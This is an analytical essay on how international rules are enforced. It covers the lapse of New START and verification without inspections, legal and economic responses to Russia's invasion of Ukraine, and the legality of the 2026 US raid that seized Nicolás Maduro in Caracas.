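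By the time the system broke down, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues' *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*. In each inspection, inspectors could catch cheating only on the missile they sampled, but a government that cheated on many missiles risked discovery at every visit. In a repeated game, a breach benefits the cheater less the sooner the other side notices it.

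### Russia stops the inspections

The two sides agreed to pause inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing American support for Ukraine. PBS reported that he objected to letting Americans inspect Russian nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat. Russia stopped the inspections and the data exchange but promised to keep to the numerical limits.

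New START had a clause for withdrawal but none for suspension, and the United States called Russia's suspension unlawful. Russia could have withdrawn legally on three months' notice. Instead, it stopped following the treaty's verification measures but kept to the limits on nuclear weapons, which it apparently still wanted.

The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections. These countermeasures were proportionate and easy to reverse, as the law requires, but they did not bring Russia back into compliance. One likely reason is that they did Russia little harm. Kristensen and colleagues call the United States the most transparent of the nuclear-armed states, with published budgets and a Congress that asks questions, so Russian planners could learn a good deal without the treaty.

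In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, on 540 missiles and bombers. The United States reported 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers in March 2023. After that, neither side published figures. The State Department could no longer confirm that Russia was complying. It concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but said Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it slightly at times. Exceeding the limit by a few warheads would have made no military difference, but the uncertainty mattered when officials had to decide whether to trust a new Russian promise.

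Putin made that promise on 22 September 2025, when he offered to keep the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did too. He said he wanted to avoid "a further strategic arms race" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The offer did not include inspections. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told *The New York Times* that "if it expires, it expires" and that he would make a better agreement. FIIA, a Finnish foreign-policy institute, advised treating the offer with suspicion because Russia had already broken the treaty's verification rules.

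### How fast either side could respond

New START left thousands of warheads in storage, and each side relied on these to enforce the treaty. If one power exceeded the limit, the other could load more warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers. The table combines estimates by Kristensen and colleagues with those in *The Aftermath*, a Federation of American Scientists publication from the same research group.

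| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available, the first within days or weeks | Hundreds of weapons, within hours or days |
| Submarine missiles | Realistically 400 to 500 more, over many months | 200 to 300 more, over months |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more, with some steps taking several years | About 400 more, over several years |

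At most, both deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation thinks this highly unlikely. Filling every submarine missile with warheads, for example, would leave commanders with fewer options for a limited strike. But the threat to respond is believable because much of the equipment already exists. In June 2025 the general in charge of the US Air Force's nuclear forces said they were ready to add warheads if ordered, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends* (2025).

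It is less clear who would win a race to load warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told the Senate that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States started one (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Russia can still put several warheads on many of its land-based missiles, which START II would have banned.

### Since 5 February 2026

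New START expired before the United States had answered Putin's offer. That day, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", and the two governments agreed to restore high-level military contacts. Their negotiators had reportedly discussed an informal promise to keep the limits for six months. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. The State Department's Christopher Yeaw later rejected the Russian offer and called New START a "bad deal".

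On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep observing the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Neither side appears to have gone well beyond them since, though outsiders can no longer check properly.

The talks have made no progress. The United States wants an agreement that includes China and covers Russia's tactical weapons, which Kristensen and colleagues estimate number about 1,794. China says that the United States and Russia must cut their arsenals first. In August the newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that Russia and the United States were not discussing the subject, and in October Vedomosti (2026) reported that Russia still saw no basis for resuming talks.

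On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps towards limits. It also had no timetable, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In a small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate. By December there were still no negotiations on limits, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

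Congress has funded work to reopen missile tubes on submarines and ordered the Pentagon to plan for more warheads on its land-based missiles. But when senior Pentagon officials previewed a review of nuclear strategy in August, they concentrated on tactical weapons and did not say whether the strategic force would grow, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). The review may also give less weight to destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) suggests this could help avoid a strategic arms race, but raises the concern that the United States will come to rely on threats to start a limited nuclear war.

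### Did the treaties restrain the powers?

Supporters of arms control point out that the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) credits treaties with allowing the United States and Russia to make enormous cuts.

A sceptic could say that the treaties recorded cuts both governments already wanted, and there is good evidence for this. In 1991 George H.W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of large numbers of tactical weapons without a treaty. In November 2001 George W. Bush said the United States would reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and six months later he and Putin signed a treaty with the same range. Both powers also stopped complying when a treaty no longer suited them. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026)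 hearing two days before New START expired, one speaker said the treaty had provided transparency only until Putin decided that compliance was no longer in Russia's interest.

The details of New START are harder to explain this way. A country that simply wanted fewer weapons would be unlikely to end up exactly one warhead below the limit. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that Russia removed warheads from several types of missile to comply. The United States disabled four launch tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines for the same reason, and Congress has now paid to reopen them. The limits therefore did change what both sides deployed, at least slightly.

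The number of warheads each power wants probably depends on what it expects from its rival, though both readings tend to assume that the number is fixed. Russia may be content with 1,550 if the United States has 1,550, but want 2,000 if the United States has 2,000. Lavrov's conditional promise has this form. If so, a treaty can change what both sides do without forcing either to act against its interests, because it gives each a reason to expect restraint from the other.

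Such an expectation can survive without a treaty in force. The US Senate never approved SALT II, a 1979 agreement on strategic weapons, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Both sides still broadly respected its limits until late 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded them.

The ten months since New START expired do not show whether the treaty restrained the United States and Russia or only recorded what they wanted. If it only recorded what they wanted, they would stay near the old limits. If it restrained them, they would still stay there for a while, because loading missiles takes months or years and both had planned their new weapons around the treaty's limits. Statistical studies of whether treaties constrain states face a similar problem, because states choose which treaties to join.

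### What fear can do without inspectors

The fear of nuclear retaliation never depended on a treaty. The United States has about 970 warheads on submarine missiles, and Russia has about 704. Submarines at sea are hard to find, so neither government can expect to destroy the other's forces in a first strike. That did not change when New START expired. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, applied similar reasoning to China in August, when he said "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate."

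But this fear mainly deters a direct attack. It doesn't stop a power from building more weapons, or from threatening a country that has none. A power has less reason to build more if it expects its rival to match the increase. If the United States adds 500 warheads and Russia does the same, both have spent money and each has 500 more warheads aimed at it. This restraint can also outlast the treaty, as long as both sides keep warheads in reserve.

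China's growing arsenal complicates nuclear restraint between the United States and Russia. The Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile of warheads is in the low 600s and expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030. Some American strategists want a larger force that could deter Russia and China at the same time. Even if the extra warheads were meant only for China, they could take the United States over the limit, and Russia's restraint depends on the United States staying within it.

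To match each other, both sides also need to know roughly what the other has, and the end of inspections does the most damage here. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 892 warheads on land-based missiles. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that those missiles could carry up to 1,200. Inspections could help narrow that gap of about 300. Without them, a cautious American planner will lean towards the higher figure and may ask for more weapons to match warheads that Russia hasn't loaded. Russian planners have the same reason to assume the worst about American submarines.

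Outside experts can't reliably tell whether a country is slightly over a limit either, though they can detect a large build-up. The estimate of 892, plus the 704 warheads on submarines, comes to 1,596, which is above the old limit even without bombers. Yet Kristensen and colleagues judge that Russia appears to have stayed below it. They expect their confidence to fall further the longer the two sides go without exchanging data.

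Intelligence services do better, and their methods led the United States, without inspections, to suspect Russia of slightly exceeding the warhead limit. The Federation also describes a proposal for "cooperative technical means", under which countries would agree to let one another's satellites count their launchers and bombers. Governments that won't admit foreign inspectors might accept this. But satellites would still not show what is inside the missiles, so such an agreement would work best with limits on launchers. The United States and the Soviet Union tried such limits in 1972, and both then put more warheads on each missile.

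## Russia's war against Ukraine

When Ukraine became independent in 1991, it had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. It gave the weapons up in return for promises from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia broke its promises in 2014, when it seized Crimea, and again on 24 February 2022, when it invaded the whole country. Russia's veto kept the Security Council from acting, and no international court has put a Russian leader on trial for the invasion. But Ukraine fought back, and several dozen states armed it, cut much of their trade with Russia or froze Russian money. Russia has suffered heavy losses from the war, almost all of them imposed by Ukraine and these states rather than by international institutions.

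### What Ukraine received for its warheads

In the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), better known as the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, would not threaten or use force against it, and would not use economic pressure to subordinate it to their interests. They also renewed a promise not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear power.

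Only two points cover what happens if things go wrong. If Ukraine faces aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used", the three powers are to seek immediate Security Council help for it, which Russia could veto. If any other question arises about the promises, the four countries "will consult", which does not commit them to any further action.

This weakness was deliberate. Ukraine had asked for security guarantees. *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, explains that American officials offered "assurances" instead, because a guarantee implied a commitment to use military force. The US government would not make that commitment, and the Senate would probably not have approved it. The officials told the Ukrainians that the United States would act if Russia broke its word, but would not send troops. Neither side foresaw an invasion,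 so they did not discuss what else the United States might do.

The parties also left open whether the memorandum was a binding treaty. According to the law and security site Lawfare, they could not have reached an agreement without doing so. Ukraine registered it with the UN in October 2014, seven months after Russia annexed Crimea. Barry Kellman, a law professor quoted in Snopes' *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?* (2022), considers it binding but without any means of enforcement. Whether it is binding makes little difference to Russia's guilt, because the UN Charter already forbade the invasion. Russia did not meet even its duty to consult, as its foreign minister stayed away when his American, British and Ukrainian counterparts met in Paris in March 2014 to discuss Crimea.

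Many Ukrainians now regret the bargain, and so does Bill Clinton, who signed it for the United States. But Ukraine probably could not have kept a working arsenal. According to CISAC, the Soviet warheads probably had a short shelf life, and most of the industry that built and maintained them was in Russia. Ukraine's economy was shrinking, and the country would have lost Western aid if it had kept the weapons. Russia might also have attacked before Ukraine could build a force able to survive a first strike.

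The agreement had a timing problem that better wording would not have solved. Ukraine handed over the last warheads in 1996, while Russia had to keep its promises indefinitely. By the time Russia broke them, Ukraine had given up its strongest deterrent, or at least the chance of acquiring it, and could not get it back.

### What the UN could and couldn't do

On 25 February 2022, Albania and the United States put a draft resolution to the Security Council that would have required Russia to stop using force and withdraw completely. Eleven members voted for it, China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed it (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Ending Ukraine Crisis*). Russia held the Council's rotating presidency that month, so its ambassador chaired the meeting.

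The sponsors had already weakened the text to attract votes. According to PBS's *United Nations Security Council holds meeting as Russian invasion of Ukraine continues*, they removed the reference to Chapter VII and a formal finding that Russia had committed acts of aggression, and changed "condemns" to "deplores". Removing the Chapter VII reference arguably brought the draft closer to the kind of resolution on which a party to a dispute must abstain. Norway's ambassador told the Council that Russia should have abstained, but the vote stood.

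The Council then referred the matter to the General Assembly by a procedural vote. On 2 March the Assembly adopted *Aggression against Ukraine* (2022), which deplored the invasion as a breach of the Charter and demanded that Russia withdraw. The Assembly has voted on the war several times since, and the table shows four of the main resolutions.

| Assembly vote | In favour | Against | Abstained | United States |
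|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 141 | 5 | 35 | In favour |
| February 2023 | 141 | 7 | 32 | In favour |
| February 2025 | 93 | 18 | 65 | Against |
| February 2026 | 107 | 12 | 51 | Abstained |

The drop in 2025 followed Donald Trump's return to the presidency. UN Geneva (2025) describes the American vote alongside Russia as a major shift. On the same day, the Security Council adopted a short American resolution that called for an end to the war without identifying who had started it. Russia voted in favour, and the Council's five other European members abstained.

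In 2026 the United States tried to remove passages on Ukraine's territorial integrity and the need for a just peace from the General Assembly's resolution. The Assembly rejected the changes by 69 votes to 11, with 62 abstentions, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *US abstains from vote on UN resolution supporting lasting peace in Ukraine* (2026). Some states abstained on the resolution itself for reasons that had little to do with the law. The United Nations' *General Assembly Marks 'Grim' Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Bahrain, speaking for the Gulf states, cited the peace talks and noted that Gulf mediation had helped bring about the exchange of more than 4,000 prisoners.

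### The two courts in The Hague

Russia has not accepted the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, so Ukraine could not sue it there for aggression. Ukraine sued instead under the Genocide Convention, which both countries had joined. Russia had claimed that it was invading to stop a genocide in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine argued that this claim was false and that the convention gave Russia no right to use force on that basis.

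On 16 March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia, by thirteen votes to two, to suspend its military operations in Ukraine immediately. The Russian and Chinese judges dissented. The order is binding, according to the Court's *The Court indicates provisional measures* (2022), but Russia continued the war. Russia had stayed away from the hearing and told the judges in writing that the Court had no jurisdiction, according to UN News' *International Court orders Russia to 'immediately suspend' military operations in Ukraine* (2022).

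Russia later won part of the jurisdictional argument. Most of the world had already concluded that the invasion was illegal, but in February 2024 the Court decided that the Genocide Convention did not allow it to rule on that question. That left only Ukraine's request for a ruling that Ukraine had not committed genocide.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals rather than states. In March 2023 it issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin over the unlawful deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine to Russia, which is a war crime. The ICC has no police and relies on its member states to arrest suspects who enter their territory. Russia, China and the United States have never joined. Russia responded to the warrant by putting the ICC's chief prosecutor on its wanted list.

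In September 2024 Mongolia became the first ICC member to host Putin after the warrant, and received him with a guard of honour. The ICC's judges found the next month that Mongolia had broken its duty to arrest him, and rejected its argument that a sitting president was immune. They referred the matter to the assembly of ICC members, which can do little more than criticise. A Mongolian government spokesman had explained that the country imported 95 percent of its petroleum products and more than 20 percent of its electricity from its neighbours. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, so it stood to lose far more by arresting Putin than by defying the ICC. Tajikistan, another member, also failed to arrest him when he visited in October 2025, as Quénivet (2026) notes in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine and Immunities*.

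The warrant has restricted Putin's diplomacy without threatening his freedom. He stayed away from a summit in South Africa in August 2023, after months of argument there over whether the government would have to arrest him. According to Snyder, writing for the Stimson Center think tank, the United States has weakened the ICC by sanctioning judges involved in cases linked to Israel.

### A tribunal that must wait for Putin to leave office

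The ICC cannot prosecute Russians for the invasion itself. Russia is not a member, and the court can try citizens of non-members for the crime of aggression only if the Security Council refers the case, which Russia would veto. The Council of Europe's *About the Special Tribunal* describes this as a gap that no existing court could fill. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that expelled Russia in March 2022, signed an agreement with Ukraine in June 2025 to create a special tribunal for the crime of aggression.

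Lawyers treat aggression as a leaders' crime, since only those who control or direct a state's actions can commit it. Yet international law shields a serving president, prime minister and foreign minister from foreign courts. In 2002 the International Court of Justice held that they could still face "certain international criminal courts", and the ICC relies on a similar distinction. But the special tribunal's founders based its jurisdiction on Ukraine's right to prosecute crimes on its own territory. Quénivet argues that the tribunal must therefore respect the same immunity as a national court would.

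The prosecutor can investigate Putin and draw up an indictment, but until he leaves office or Russia waives his immunity, a judge cannot confirm it and the tribunal cannot issue a warrant for him. The tribunal can try generals and other officials in their absence, but European Pravda's *Ukrainian President's Office explains how special tribunal on Russian aggression will work* (2025) says that it cannot do so for the president, prime minister and foreign minister while they hold office. Once they leave, their former positions will no longer protect them. Under the Russian constitution as amended in 2020, Putin could remain president until 2036.

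The ICC can pursue Putin now for deporting children, but it cannot pursue him for starting the war. That charge falls to the tribunal, which cannot pursue him yet.

Supporters of indictments that nobody can yet enforce often cite Slobodan Milošević, whom a UN tribunal indicted in 1999 while he was president of Yugoslavia. Quénivet quotes one account in which the indictment weakened his authority at home and changed how others dealt with him. But Serbia handed him over in June 2001, after he had lost power and just before an aid conference that the United States had threatened to boycott. Foreign governments do not have such financial leverage over Russia.

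### What Russia's rivals did

Ukraine's supporters penalized Russia faster than any court could. In the first days of the war, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and others froze about $300 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, nearly half of its reserves. Most of the money is in the EU, mainly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. The same states excluded major Russian banks from the main international payment-messaging network, restricted exports of advanced technology and later capped the price at which their shippers and insurers would handle Russian oil.

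They also armed Ukraine. By the end of 2024, the Kiel Institute, a German research centre that tracks the support, had counted about €132 billion in aid from Europe and €114 billion from the United States. About half of all aid was military. In 2025 the Trump administration largely stopped donating new weapons, and European governments began to buy American ones for Ukraine. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War, joined in 2023 and 2024.

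The cost of the sanctions to Russia is hard to separate from the cost of the war. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the Russian economy to shrink by 8.5 percent that year. It shrank by between 1 and 2 percent, then grew by roughly 4 percent in each of the next two years as the government spent heavily on weapons and soldiers' pay. Growth fell to about 1 percent in 2025. The US Treasury estimated in December 2023 that the economy was more than 5 percent smaller than forecasters had expected before the war. That is a serious loss, but governments have kept fighting wars despite larger ones.

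Russia has suffered its heaviest losses on the battlefield. In June 2025 Britain's defence ministry estimated that more than a million Russian soldiers had been killed or wounded. The British government supports Ukraine, so its figure should be treated with some caution, but independent estimates are also very high. Ukraine's army inflicted most of these casualties, largely with donated weapons and ammunition.

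None of these consequences made Russia withdraw. By the time most of them arrived, Putin had already risked his position on the war, and complying with the law would have meant giving up land Russia had seized with heavy losses. The threat of sanctions might have worked better before the invasion, if he had believed they would be this severe.

### Why nobody went to war with Russia

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it had neither a Security Council veto nor nuclear weapons, and within months it faced a large army acting with the Council's authority. Russia had both when it invaded Ukraine. Joe Biden said in March 2022 that a direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be a third world war, and he refused to send troops or enforce a no-fly zone. Putin had encouraged this caution by putting his nuclear forces on higher alert three days into the invasion.

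Fear of escalation also limited what Ukraine received. The United States did not let Ukraine fire long-range American missiles into Russia until November 2024. Deterrence also restrained Russia, which in those years did not openly attack the bases in Poland through which much of the aid passed. Nuclear weapons on both sides thus kept the war from spreading, but they also let Russia fight it without facing the armies of Ukraine's strongest supporters.

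Most of the world's governments did not impose sanctions. China and India abstained in the Security Council and bought large amounts of discounted Russian oil. Russia's share of India's oil imports rose from very little before the war to more than a third. Turkey, the Gulf states, and most of Africa and Latin America also kept trading with Russia. Iran supplied it with attack drones, and North Korea sent shells and soldiers.

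Russia lost many of its best customers and suppliers but kept access to China, the world's largest manufacturer. It now depends on China much more than before, which gives Beijing some power to restrain it. China has not used this power to end the war. At the UN in February 2026, China's delegate called for a "more balanced" security architecture in Europe and urged the parties to keep negotiating.

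### The war and the cases in December 2026

The war continues. Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November and agreed on a large prisoner exchange, but made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees. On 7 December the Kremlin said there were no plans for another round of talks before the end of the year, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026).

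*Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) describes growing doubts about the American effort and daily attacks on Kyiv in early December. Britain and France accused Russia of "blatant stalling tactics". France and the three Baltic states have called for an immediate ceasefire as a first step, while the Kremlin says the aim should be peace rather than a temporary truce, as the Russian business outlet RBC reports.

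The special tribunal is not yet operating. Anderson (2026), in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its "skeleton phase"*, reports that 36 states and the EU created it in May. At least 16 must ratify the agreement before it can start work. Ukraine became the tenth when its parliament voted to ratify on 25 November, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among the ten. Putin has not been arrested on the ICC's warrant.

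A settlement could trade away much of this. An American peace plan that leaked in November 2025 would have given everyone involved in the war a full amnesty, lifted sanctions on Russia in stages, and treated Crimea and the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian in practice. The plan later changed many times, but it made the prosecutions and sanctions open to negotiation along with territory.

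### Did the law help to build the coalition?

A sceptic can point out that Russia disobeyed every binding order to stop. The timing of the sanctions also supports the sceptic's case. The EU announced comprehensive sanctions on 24 February 2022, the day before the veto and six days before the Assembly declared the invasion illegal, so European governments evidently didn't need a UN vote to recognise a threat on their border.

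Membership of the coalition also suggests that law played a limited role. In March 2022, 141 states voted to name Russia as the aggressor, but only about forty governments imposed significant sanctions, and most of those were in Europe or allied with the United States. Around a hundred states therefore agreed that Russia had broken the law but imposed no significant sanctions. The American votes are even harder to reconcile with a strong role for law. The United States changed its vote in 2025 because it had a new president, although the invasion was still as illegal as it had been in 2022.

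The case for the law's influence rests on how governments justified and coordinated their actions. In the Council on 25 February, Ireland's ambassador condemned a flagrant violation of the Charter and backed the EU's sanctions in the same speech. Norway's ambassador promised to join in "swift and concrete countermeasures". The Charter gave governments with very different interests one simple accusation to make. The Budapest Memorandum was similarly useful, and Lawfare notes that Ukraine's supporters used it to rally help and pressure Russia. However, speeches are weak evidence, because a government acting entirely from self-interest would also choose the most respectable reason available.

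Better evidence comes from states with little at stake. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions within days, despite its tradition of neutrality. Singapore is thousands of miles from the war and very rarely imposes sanctions without a Security Council decision, but it restricted exports to Russia and banks' dealings with it. Its government argued that a small country cannot accept a world in which the strong take what they want. That argument is self-interested, but Singapore's interest is in keeping the rule against conquest. Without that rule, it would have had much less reason to care about Ukraine.

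The law also shaped what the coalition did with Russia's central bank reserves. International law protects a foreign central bank's property, and a countermeasure should be reversible, so governments froze the reserves but did not confiscate them. They used the income from the reserves to support a $50 billion loan to Ukraine. In December 2025 the EU agreed to keep the reserves frozen indefinitely. It considered using them for a much larger loan, but Belgium feared lawsuits and Russian retaliation, and EU leaders decided to borrow €90 billion instead. European officials also worried that other countries would stop keeping reserves in euros, so they had a self-interested reason as well as a legal one not to confiscate Russia's. Even so, the prospect of a court ruling seems to have restrained Belgium more than Russia.

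A comparison with 2014 can help separate the two explanations. Russia's seizure of Crimea broke the same rules as the 2022 invasion, and the Assembly declared the referendum there invalid by 100 votes to 11. But the sanctions were much milder, and the next year European companies agreed to build a new gas pipeline from Russia. The danger to Europe was far greater in 2022, which suggests that interest decided how much loss states were willing to accept. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have accepted as much to oppose a war that was equally dangerous but lawful.

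Researchers would learn more from an equally clear breach by a power the coalition does not fear. In Verbruggen (2026), *The UN, the international order and the 'Board of Peace'*, Oona Hathaway says that nothing like the response to Russia followed the American use of force in Venezuela and Iran, and calls the silence "pretty deafening". Cabinet papers could also help once governments release them. The law influenced the decision to impose sanctions if ministers approved them only after lawyers had assured them that Russia's breach made the measures legal, but probably did not if ministers consulted the lawyers only after deciding.

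A peace settlement would be another test. The United States refused for half a century to recognise the Soviet Union's 1940 annexation of the Baltic states, long after it had lost any realistic hope of reversing it, and the three countries regained their independence in 1991 with their legal claims intact. If governments resume trade with Russia but still refuse to recognise its conquests, the rule against recognising conquest will have outlasted the interests that first brought the coalition together. The sceptic will have the better case if they recognise the new borders in exchange for cheaper gas.

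## The United States' use of force in Venezuela and Iran in 2026

In early 2026 the United States used force against two countries in ways that most international lawyers consider illegal, and it faced very few of the consequences that Russia had faced for invading Ukraine. On 3 January American troops raided Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, starting a war that has not ended. Russia and China condemned the raid on Caracas but did little else. Iran is far weaker than either, yet it did more to restrain the United States, mainly by blocking the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's oil.

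### The raid on Caracas

The United States had been putting pressure on Maduro for months. From September 2025 its forces attacked boats that it accused of carrying drugs. By the time of the raid they had carried out 35 strikes and killed at least 115 people, according to *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela*, an article in the online law journal Just Security. In December the United States began blockading tankers carrying Venezuelan oil.

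The raid began at about two in the morning and lasted less than two and a half hours. More than 150 military aircraft took part, bombing air defences while soldiers from Delta Force, an army special operations unit, fought their way into Maduro's compound. The Americans then flew Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, to New York to face drug and weapons charges. Venezuela's interior minister said at least 100 people had died, though other counts are lower. Cuba, which had security forces in the country, said it had lost 32 men. Seven American soldiers were hurt.

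Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council two days later that this was "a law enforcement operation in furtherance of lawful indictments" and that there was no war against Venezuela. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the air strikes had protected the people making the arrest. But on the day of the raid, Donald Trump had announced, "We are going to run the country" until there could be a transition, a statement Guterres (2026) quoted to the Council in *Secretary-General's Remarks to the Security Council on Venezuela*. Trump's announcement made the law enforcement account hard to believe, because arresting a president does not normally involve taking over his government.

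### The legal case against the raid

The Security Council had not authorised the raid, so under the Charter's ban on force only self-defence could justify it. The ban applies even if a state calls its operation an arrest. The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department whose advice binds the executive branch, approved the plan in a 22-page memo dated 23 December. Its lawyers acknowledged that the operation would be a use of force, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers*.

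Self-defence requires an armed attack, and an American representative had told the Council in October 2025 that, in Trump's judgment, the drug cartels' actions amounted to one. But many steps separate a cartel from an American death. Smugglers have to get the cocaine into the country, other gangs distribute it, and a dealer sells it to a willing buyer, who almost always survives. Just Security adds that the cartels don't want to kill their customers.

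Even if trafficking could count as an attack, the United States would have to show that Venezuela was responsible for it. The effective-control test, which cleared the United States of responsibility for the contras' abuses in 1986, now works against its case by requiring proof that Venezuela had effective control over the traffickers. *The U.S. Strikes Against Venezuela and the Credibility of the Anti-Aggression Norm* (2026), an essay on the German law blog Völkerrechtsblog, finds no public evidence of such control.

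The government's secret evidence seems to have been no better. The Justice Department's lawyers wrote that the intelligence agencies had struggled to corroborate reports that Maduro personally directed the trafficking. They also wrote that military commanders had not described his actions as a direct or imminent threat to American forces.

The law enforcement argument fails because a country's officers may make an arrest in another country only if that country consents, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Maduro's Capture Was Not a Legal "Law Enforcement Operation"* (2026) explains. The United States may prosecute some crimes that foreigners commit abroad, so the indictment itself could be valid, but a valid indictment does not authorize an arrest in Venezuela. After Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, the Security Council, with American support, asked Israel to make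 reparation.

Maduro also had the immunity of a serving head of state, the same immunity that prevents the special tribunal for Ukraine from issuing a warrant for Vladimir Putin. Waltz replied that Maduro "was not a head of state", because he had held on to power illegitimately. Most observers agree that Maduro lost the 2024 election. But if refusing to recognise a leader removed his immunity, any government could make a foreign president liable to arrest by announcing that it no longer recognised him.

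### Did Venezuela's rightful government consent?

*Was Trump's Maduro Operation Illegal?* (Kontorovich, 2026) offers a more serious defence than the administration's. Kontorovich, a legal scholar at the conservative Heritage Foundation, thinks the response of the Venezuelan opposition candidate, Edmundo González, could count as consent to the raid. A state may use force on another's territory if that country's government agrees, and the United States has recognised González as the winner of the 2024 election since the Biden administration. González did not object to the raid. He told Venezuelans that these were "decisive hours" and reposted a message from his ally María Corina Machado that the hour of freedom had come.

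He argues that each state has to judge for itself who governs another country, because no authority above states can decide. He admits that this invites abuse. Russia, for example, claimed an invitation from Ukraine's ousted president when it seized Crimea. But he doesn't think the United States rejected Maduro as a pretext for war, since the Biden administration rejected him without planning an attack.

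International law usually treats whoever controls a country as its government, however he came to power. By that test, only Maduro's government could have consented to the raid. States have made exceptions to restore elected leaders after a coup, but Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) notes that these generally need a mandate from the Security Council or a credible regional organisation. Kontorovich cites the American intervention in Haiti on behalf of its deposed president, but the Council had authorised it. González also spoke only after the raid, so he seems to have been approving it rather than inviting it.

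The argument is even harder to reconcile with what the United States did next. Machado called for González to take office, but Trump dismissed the idea and worked with Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez. Jarast (2026) remarks in *Venezuela Beyond the Use of Force and Maduro's Immunity* that González was apparently the rightful president only until 2 January. If his consent made the raid lawful, the United States should have continued to treat him as president afterwards.

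Kontorovich's fallback argument is that Venezuela may have had no recognised government at all, and so nobody whose refusal counted. Jarast answers that a state keeps its sovereignty even when others do not recognise its government, and that withholding recognition gives nobody a right to depose that government.

### What other governments did

The Security Council met on 5 January and was sharply divided, according to the United Nations' *Threats to international peace and security* (2026). Just Security's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries' Reactions to Operation Absolute Resolve to Capture Maduro* collects the speeches. Russia and China condemned the raid, as did Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico. Argentina praised Trump's "decision and determination", and Paraguay welcomed Maduro's removal. France said the operation conflicted with the ban on force. Britain called Maduro's claim to power fraudulent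 and affirmed its commitment to the Charter, but did not say whether the United States had broken it.

Denmark's ambassador said that the inviolability of borders was not up for negotiation. She was probably also thinking of Greenland, a Danish territory that Trump had been threatening to take. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2026) reported that Greenland was at the front of the Europeans' minds. The meeting ended without a resolution, so the United States did not need to use its veto.

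Little action followed the speeches. Nobody froze American reserves or sent Venezuela weapons to fight back. Russia and China kept talking to Trump, and in November Xi Jinping hosted him and Putin in Shenzhen. Colombia, which had called the raid an act of aggression, joined an American-led campaign against drug traffickers in August.

Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told Verbruggen that the state of the UN was not among the top 20 or 30 concerns of European governments. They were worried about tariffs, NATO and Russia, and did not want to confront the United States over Venezuela.

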